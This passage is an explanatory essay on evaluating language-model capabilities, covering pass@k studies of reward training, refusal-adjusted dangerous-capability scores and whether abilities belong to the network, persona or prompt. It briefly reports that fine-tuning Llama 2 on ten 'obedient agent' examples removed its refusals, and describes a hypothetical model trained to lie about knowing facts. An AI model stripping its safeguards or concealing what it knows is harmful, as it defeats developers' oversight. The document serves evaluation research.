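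Some researchers have since argued that reward training does add abilities, but that these don't show up in the overall figures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that most of the training goes into problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its chance per attempt is probably around 12%, so it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

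Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks.

This is evidence of new abilities, but it has the same weakness as the claim about forgotten facts. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts more than three-quarters of the time, so some of the "new" problems may have been solvable before. The final method also beat the base model by only 0.4 points or less on three of four benchmarks at 256 attempts. Its 10-point gain on the fourth, the AIME 2025 competition, amounts to three more problems out of 30.

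*Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that after standard reward training, the model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. A small change in the total can therefore hide many gains and losses on individual problems, though some of both will occur by chance whenever researchers draw new samples.

Part of the difficulty is that a model can't learn from successes it never has. A common training method samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt $i$ the weight

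$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoided this by penalising wrong answers even when the whole group had failed.

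In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they gave the model the teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with reward training. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, since the model may have learned new methods from the teacher, which reward training then made reliable.

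The effect of reward training may also depend on what training came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reward training applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from example solutions, reward training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and questions it had to answer in steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the model solved 77 before reward training and 81 after it. It solved five questions it had failed before training and failed one it had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence of a new ability.

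The contrast is stronger with a copy of the model trained to imitate worked examples for the same training questions, which solved only 73 of the 100. The reward-trained copy solved nine questions that the imitation-trained copy missed, and missed only one that the imitation-trained copy solved. On maths without a search tool, the score stayed at 84 after reward training. The starting model was already a chat model, so the comparison shows the effect of further post-training, not the difference between a base model and a chat model.

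Researchers also disagree about what a rise in pass@256 shows. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that a small model's pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during reward training. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. Cai, Fang and colleagues treat a rise in pass@256 as evidence that training has extended what a model can do. The high starting score shows that most of the solutions were available early on, but it is not evidence about the problems the model solved only later.

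Part of the dispute is about what should count as an ability. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. Yue and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to a realistic number of attempts, but any such limit is partly arbitrary. If any nonzero chance of success counts as an ability, training that raised the chance from one in a billion to one in two would add no ability, but most people would say the model had learned to solve the problem.

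Small gains in reliability can also have large effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. By raising reliability, reward training could make a long task practical without teaching the model any step it couldn't already do. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and trained them briefly, so they are a poor guide to what the much longer training at leading companies can add.

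### Testing models that don't refuse

Developers have to account for refusals when they test for dangerous capabilities, because someone who obtained the weights might be able to remove the refusals with little effort. Zheng, Cai and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama 2 on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

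Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions but have not been trained to refuse. While developing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions, versions with the usual safety training, and the final release candidate. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A base model would be less suitable because it has not learned to carry out a long task from instructions. A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, so its score is only an estimate of what the released model could do if it did not refuse.

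In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) instead reports an adjusted score, using probes to identify refusals and counting each one as a success. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its ordinary score is 40%, and its adjusted score is 70%. This is a cautious estimate for a safety decision, since the model would probably fail some of the tasks it refused. It is less useful for comparing two models, because the adjusted score also rises when a model refuses tasks it would otherwise have failed. The adjustment also doesn't correct for failures caused by a poor prompt, so the model's real ability could be higher than the adjusted score.

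## Does the capability belong to the network or to the character?

Suppose a chat model solves a problem when prompted to act as a "maths teacher" but gets it wrong without a role. We could credit the ability to the network, to the teacher character, or to the network together with its prompt. Test results are best read as facts about a network with a prompt. The weights limit what any prompt can achieve, and what counts as success often depends on the character. People who disagree about where the ability belongs may agree on what a model will write, but they draw different conclusions when it fails a test.

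Three cases show where the answers differ:

- A chess network plays better when the game record begins with the names and ratings of strong players. (This is partly hypothetical, because Karvonen got such an effect by changing activations and not by changing the text.)
- A chat model gives worse answers when it plays an uneducated person.
- A base model recalls the area of a lake, but its chat version doesn't.

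The lake example compares two sets of weights, so it can't be a test of characters alone.

### The network computes every answer

The argument for the network is that a persona changes only the text that the weights process. A character may therefore have less knowledge than the network, but it can't give an answer that the network is unable to compute.

Anthropic accepts this limit in its persona selection model. According to this theory, a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The theory predicts human-like behaviour, so it has to explain mistakes that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the Rs in "strawberry".

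Anthropic compares these mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have tried to write a knowledgeable character without knowing the boiling point. Or the number may have nothing to do with the character, for instance if the author is hiding a coded message in the digits. Only such a hidden purpose would count against the theory. Anthropic thinks the network miscounts the letters because the network itself lacks the right number. It may be portraying a competent Assistant, but how well it does so is "bounded by the LLM's actual capabilities".

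A wrong answer in a persona experiment can mean either that the character would be expected to make that mistake or that the network can't do better in any role. Asking the same question under other roles helps distinguish these explanations. If the network reliably answers correctly in at least one role, it has the ability, but failure in a single role is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Predicting someone can be harder than being them

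In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) gives a reason to think that a network could be more capable than the people it imitates. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. The writer only had to choose 1,009 and 2,003 and multiply them. A network that reads from left to right sees 2,021,027 first, and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to manage this with large primes. The example shows only that some text is harder to predict than to write. News stories are similar, because the reporter only had to write down what had already happened.

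Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human error. An actress who plays you perfectly has to work out which mistakes you would make, but she doesn't have to be prone to them herself. Similarly, a network that convincingly plays an uneducated person isn't necessarily as ignorant as that person.

Critics in the comments objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Perfect prediction is beyond any human, but no network achieves it, and predicting text moderately well may be much easier than being a person. Defenders read the essay as claiming only that training to predict text keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human level. That seems right, but neither claim shows what a particular network can do.

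A network also doesn't always need the right answer to predict a wrong one. In the earlier walking problem, for example, it can predict that a pupil will take the midpoint of the two speeds without working out the true average. A convincing portrayal of ignorance therefore doesn't prove that the network has hidden knowledge, though it may.

### What the weights leave open

The main difficulty with crediting the network with the capability is that the weights don't answer questions by themselves. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. They treat how tokens are chosen and how the prompt is worded as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting antiques.

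An ability requires reliable success, and how reliably a language model succeeds depends on the prompt. Producing the right answer under some conditions isn't enough, because almost anything could do that. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and chooses every token at random. Nobody would say UNIFORM can do mathematics, even though it has some chance of writing any proof that fits within its length limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer once in $10^{50}$ attempts.

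The weights also don't determine what the task is. When Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format, the model continued with technical metadata for a programming notebook. Anthropic suggests that the model had treated the request as text inside such a file. The continuation is useless as a poem but may be a good prediction of what comes next in the file, so whether it is a failure depends on what the output was supposed to be.

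### Only a character has something to get right

A character can supply a purpose that the network lacks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use "simulator" for the network together with its sampling method and user interface. They consider the simulator far more powerful than any of its characters in one sense, because its capacity is at least the sum of theirs. It is weaker in another sense because it has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions", while a character can appear to want something and to act on it.

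In one of their examples, a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When a user asks who the current champions are, the model names France, which won in 2018. This is a plausible continuation of a text written between the two tournaments. It is a mistake only because the model is playing a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, who should know the answer or admit not knowing it.

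*You've never talked to a language model* (2023) makes a related point with chess. If two people had to swap sides in the middle of a game, they would be thrown and would probably play worse for a while, whereas two chess engines would be unaffected. The essay argues that it likewise makes no difference to a language model which speaker it is, so the model holds the information in a conversation without taking part in it.

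This describes base models better than chat models, and Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on base models. Anthropic found signs that post-training can affect what a network writes even when the Assistant isn't speaking. In one test, a user told the Assistant that it would get a probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the network had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base version typically showed no preference.

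One explanation is that the network has acquired preferences of its own. Another is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes. Anthropic doesn't think the result settles the question, but the result does make it harder to treat a chat model's network as a neutral simulator.

The answer also depends on whether "the character" means the one the prompt describes or the one the network performs. A prompt can describe the greatest mathematician alive, and the resulting character may still miscount the letters in a word. Nothing in the description would lead us to expect such failures, which Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, attributes to the way the network splits words into tokens. An ability that belongs to the described character may exist only in the story. To explain the limits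 of the performed character's ability, we need facts about the network.

*Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. It contrasts this with realism, the view that the model has the persona's mental states, and with simulationism, the view that the model simulates the persona. A fictional persona can still give useful answers. The police can't hire a detective from a novel to solve a real case, but a user can give a fictional maths teacher a new problem and get a correct solution.

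Dung and Thormann (2026), who ask what evidence would separate role-play from genuine agency, discuss a model that describes its supposed stage fright. If the model is only playing a role, there may be no fear at all. Ability is different, because a sum the model computes while playing a role is just as correct as it would be otherwise.

### Is anyone playing the role?

An actor who plays a bad pianist may be an excellent pianist. We credit the ability to the actor because there is a person behind the role. If something similar stood behind the Assistant, it would be the obvious thing to credit with the model's abilities.

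Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that a character has no mind separate from its player's. In their opening example, Roberta and Callum play Dungeons and Dragons as a Ruthless Queen and a bard. An observer could predict the game by attributing beliefs and desires to the characters, but could predict it equally well by considering only the players, who want to keep the game going and have ideas about how their characters behave. The players' beliefs and desires also explain what happens when they step out of character to argue about the rules, so there is no reason to attribute additional minds to the characters.

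Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because they see no second mind behind the character. Several copies of a network, or several different models, may produce one character's replies. Outside a dialogue, the network's output can look like the notebook metadata above, and beliefs and desires don't help explain such text. They conclude that it is simpler to credit the character with a mind than to look for one behind it. Their case depends on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour. They don't claim to have shown that this view is correct, and they leave open whether characters are conscious.

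Jonathan Birch considers the lasting companion in a chat an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia or Texas, with only a written record connecting them. Keeling and Street disagree, arguing that the character exists in the conversation and not inside any one machine. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn.

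They also contrast a character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. A second castaway would have no reason to agree with Chuck about what Wilson would do next, but two chatbot users can separately predict whether a character will refuse a request and then check who was right.

We can make and check predictions about a character's abilities in the same way, so those abilities are more than a user's projection. But a character's beliefs and desires are not always the best basis for a prediction. For example, knowing how the model splits text into tokens helps more than knowing about mathematicians when predicting whether the great mathematician will miscount the letters in "strawberry".

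In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes another candidate. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities that each belong to a single conversation thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) describes the question of where this entity is located as reasonably interesting but a dead end.

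An entity that exists for only one conversation doesn't last long enough to have a test score. Testers normally put each question in a new conversation, so MMLU's 14,042 questions would involve 14,042 entities. Each would answer one question, rightly or wrongly, and none would have a score of 71.6%. A score has to belong to something that recurs across conversations, such as the network with a particular prompt.

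### What "the model can" means

Milička comes close to this view. He argues that nobody can assess a model's abilities without having it simulate something, so "large language models can" means "we have found an entity based on this model that can". Saying that they cannot do something means only that nobody has found such an entity. Milička applies this to one of his own titles, which said that models can downplay their abilities to fit a persona. He writes that, more strictly, people can use these models to simulate entities with different abilities.

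Taken literally, however, this makes an ability depend on who has looked for it. GPT-3 would have become better at French on the day someone wrote a clearer prompt. It is more natural to say that the ability was already there and the new prompt revealed it. The claim is then about which prompts exist, not which ones people have found:

$$\text{Can}(\theta, T) \iff \text{there is a prompt } p \text{ in } \mathcal{P} \text{ with } M_\theta(p, T) \ge c$$

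As before, $M_\theta(p,T)$ is the score of a network with weights $\theta$ on task $T$ under prompt $p$. The set of prompts we allow is $\mathcal{P}$, and the score we require is $c$. One reliable success is enough to establish an ability. Many failures in a thorough search make the ability less likely but don't rule it out.

The obvious objection is that this makes abilities trivial. If $\mathcal{P}$ includes every possible prompt, then for any exam it includes a prompt containing the answer key, and any model that can copy text can pass. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's reply of 57 is correct but doesn't show that it can add.

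An expert persona is much harder to dismiss in this way, because "You are a chemist" contains no chemistry. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits of information, so a five-token persona carries at most about 83. The answer key to a test with four options per question takes two bits per question, or about 28,000 bits for the 14,042 questions in MMLU. Even if the five tokens were a code for the answers, they could specify only about 41 of them.

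This defence works only if the persona stays the same for the whole test. If each question gets a new role, like those Gemma-2-27B wrote, the role can carry information about the question.

Many prompts fall between a persona and an answer key, such as a worked example or a textbook chapter. A model that passes a chemistry exam after reading the chapter has shown that it can use a textbook, but not that it already knew chemistry. The existential definition alone can't distinguish the two, so we have to decide which prompts to allow.

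### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities by saying that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to language models. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where it "tries". They count a model as trying to add if adding best explains its output.

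One way to check this is to change the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes. The table applies this to Harding and Sharadin's examples.

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | Answer becomes 58 | Answer stays 57 | The model adds |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 | It repeats the number |
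| "Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34?" | Answer varies at random | Answer varies at random | It picks a number |

This gives a second reply to the triviality objection. A prompt that contains the answer key doesn't count, because a model that copies from it isn't trying to solve the problems. If we change a problem without changing the key, the model will give the old answer.

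The test is harder to apply to personas. Replacing "You are a chemist" with "You are a blacksmith" doesn't change the chemistry question, so a model that is trying to answer it should give the same reply. If the reply changes, the model may be answering as the character would. But Harding and Sharadin also treat the prompt as a background condition, which a tester would hold fixed. They don't say whether a tester should vary a persona or hold it fixed.

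Harding and Sharadin's account handles refusals by leaving them out. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous tasks, the model succeeded on 40 of the 70 it attempted, so its score would be 57%, compared with an ordinary score of 40% and OpenAI's adjusted score of 70%. This figure is misleading if the model refuses mainly the hardest tasks, and Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on it when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

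They also use the conditional to compare prompting methods. They suggest that worked examples help get a model to try the intended task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Personas seem able to affect either. The librarian role made Claude less likely to try, and the roles that led ChatGPT to write out its reasoning made it more likely to succeed.

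### Who does the trying?

Suppose a chat model plays a weak student and gets a sum wrong. Within the story, the student did their best and failed, so the student can't do the sum. But if the best explanation of the output is that the model was portraying a weak student, the model wasn't trying to do the sum, so the wrong answer isn't evidence about whether the model can do it.

Astral Codex Ten's explanation of GPT's stupid first answer has the same form, since it implies that the model wasn't trying to answer the question.

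In a more complicated example from Anthropic, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up.

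The user would get the same denial either way. A lying Alice knows the answer and withholds it, while Bob doesn't know it and isn't lying. The network contains the information in both cases. A follow-up question about another event from 2023 might distinguish the two, since Alice should know about it and Bob shouldn't. However, the network could switch back to Alice for that question, so a correct reply wouldn't rule out that the denial came from Bob.

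The conditional analysis also has well-known counterexamples. A person may be able to dance but flail whenever she tries, because trying makes her nervous. On one repair, she can dance if there is something else she could try that would result in her dancing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that such an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce it.

The evidence so far doesn't show that a role works where every plain instruction fails. A model could conceivably reason badly when a user asks it to be accurate but well when the user asks it to act as a teacher, and that would be a good reason to use personas.

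Harding and Sharadin also consider a model trained so well that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still succeed if it tried. Yet it seems odd to say the model can do something no prompt could make it do. They admit this is a problem for the simple version of their account.

### Packed glass and hot glass

A fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it may survive a fall. Philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. Abilities can be masked too. Harding and Sharadin discuss a vase in thick bubble wrap, which a person has the general ability to break but can't break at the moment. Similarly, a perfect content filter would stop a chatbot from displaying harmful text, but the underlying model would keep the general ability to write it.

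General and specific abilities matter to different people. A trainee teacher using a simulated pupil sold with a fixed system prompt wants to know what that product will do, while someone worried about misuse of downloadable weights wants to know what the model could do under any prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all tests as part of the model. The pupil's system prompt might then count as part of the model for the teacher but not for the person worried about misuse, so the line between a network and its prompt is partly a matter of convention.

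A low-knowledge persona leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model will answer as well as before once someone removes the persona. In that sense, the persona hides an ability the model still has. But this doesn't show what happened while the model was in character.

A persona could suppress an ability in two ways. It might leave the network's search for the answer intact and change only the reply, as packing protects a glass that is still fragile. Or it might disrupt the search so that the network never finds the answer, as heat softens glass so that it bends instead of shattering. In both cases the ability would return when the persona was gone, just as glass can shatter again once it is unpacked or has cooled.

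Sturgeon and colleagues probed Llama 3.3 70B as it played historical characters. The characters changed what the model said about itself much more than they changed its internal signs of truth, which suggests that knowledge of simple facts, at least, belongs to the network. On problems that take several steps, capability may depend more on the character, because a mistake in one step changes what the network has to work with in the next.

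### The three cases compared

This table shows what each view implies about the cases at the start.

| Owner of the ability | Chess network told of strong players | Chat model as an uneducated person | Fact only the base version recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | It could make the stronger moves all along | It still knows the answers | There are two networks, which may differ in what they know |
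| Character | A stronger player has replaced a weaker one | The character doesn't know them | No verdict unless both networks play the same character |
| Network with its prompt | It plays better with this header | It can answer, but not under this prompt | The base version can, and nobody has found a prompt that works for the chat version |

In the chess case, the header names players but contains no moves, so the prompt doesn't supply the answers. Without the header, the network may have been predicting the moves of average players, and a blunder could have been a good prediction. If so, it makes little sense to call its blunders failed attempts to win. But the stronger player that appears with the header isn't really the person named there, since the name Magnus Carlsen won't make a network play as well as Carlsen. Some networks in the *Transcendence* study played better than everyone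 whose games they had learned from, so their skill didn't belong to any one player they could have been imitating.

Uneducated personas are a problem for the character view because a model may not play them consistently. When Balog and Bakken told recent models to act like fifth-graders, the models still got more than 95% of the reading questions right. An experimenter who wants to attribute an ability to "the fifth-grader" has to say whether that means the child described in the prompt, who was supposed to make mistakes, or the character that appears in the replies. The other two views avoid this problem because they attribute the score to the model under that prompt, whether or not it plays a believable child.

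In the lake case, the first explanation to rule out is a difference in character. Khalil and Mourad nearly ruled this out for gemma-3-27b, because the gap remained when both versions completed the same kind of unfinished sentence with no assistant character involved.

Even so, the network may still store the fact. Anthropic's coin test suggests that the Assistant's habits can spread into text outside the chat format, and the chat version might recall facts less well for a similar reason. In that case, a better prompt could restore its recall. If post-training has erased the fact, a prompt can help only by supplying it.

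Harding and Sharadin count the base and chat versions as two different models because further training changes the weights. But they also note that if a little extra training gets a model to do something, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. That is a reason to test the chat version by brief retraining. Without such a test, we know only that the chat version didn't give the area in about ten answers to each of a few wordings, not that it can't recall it.
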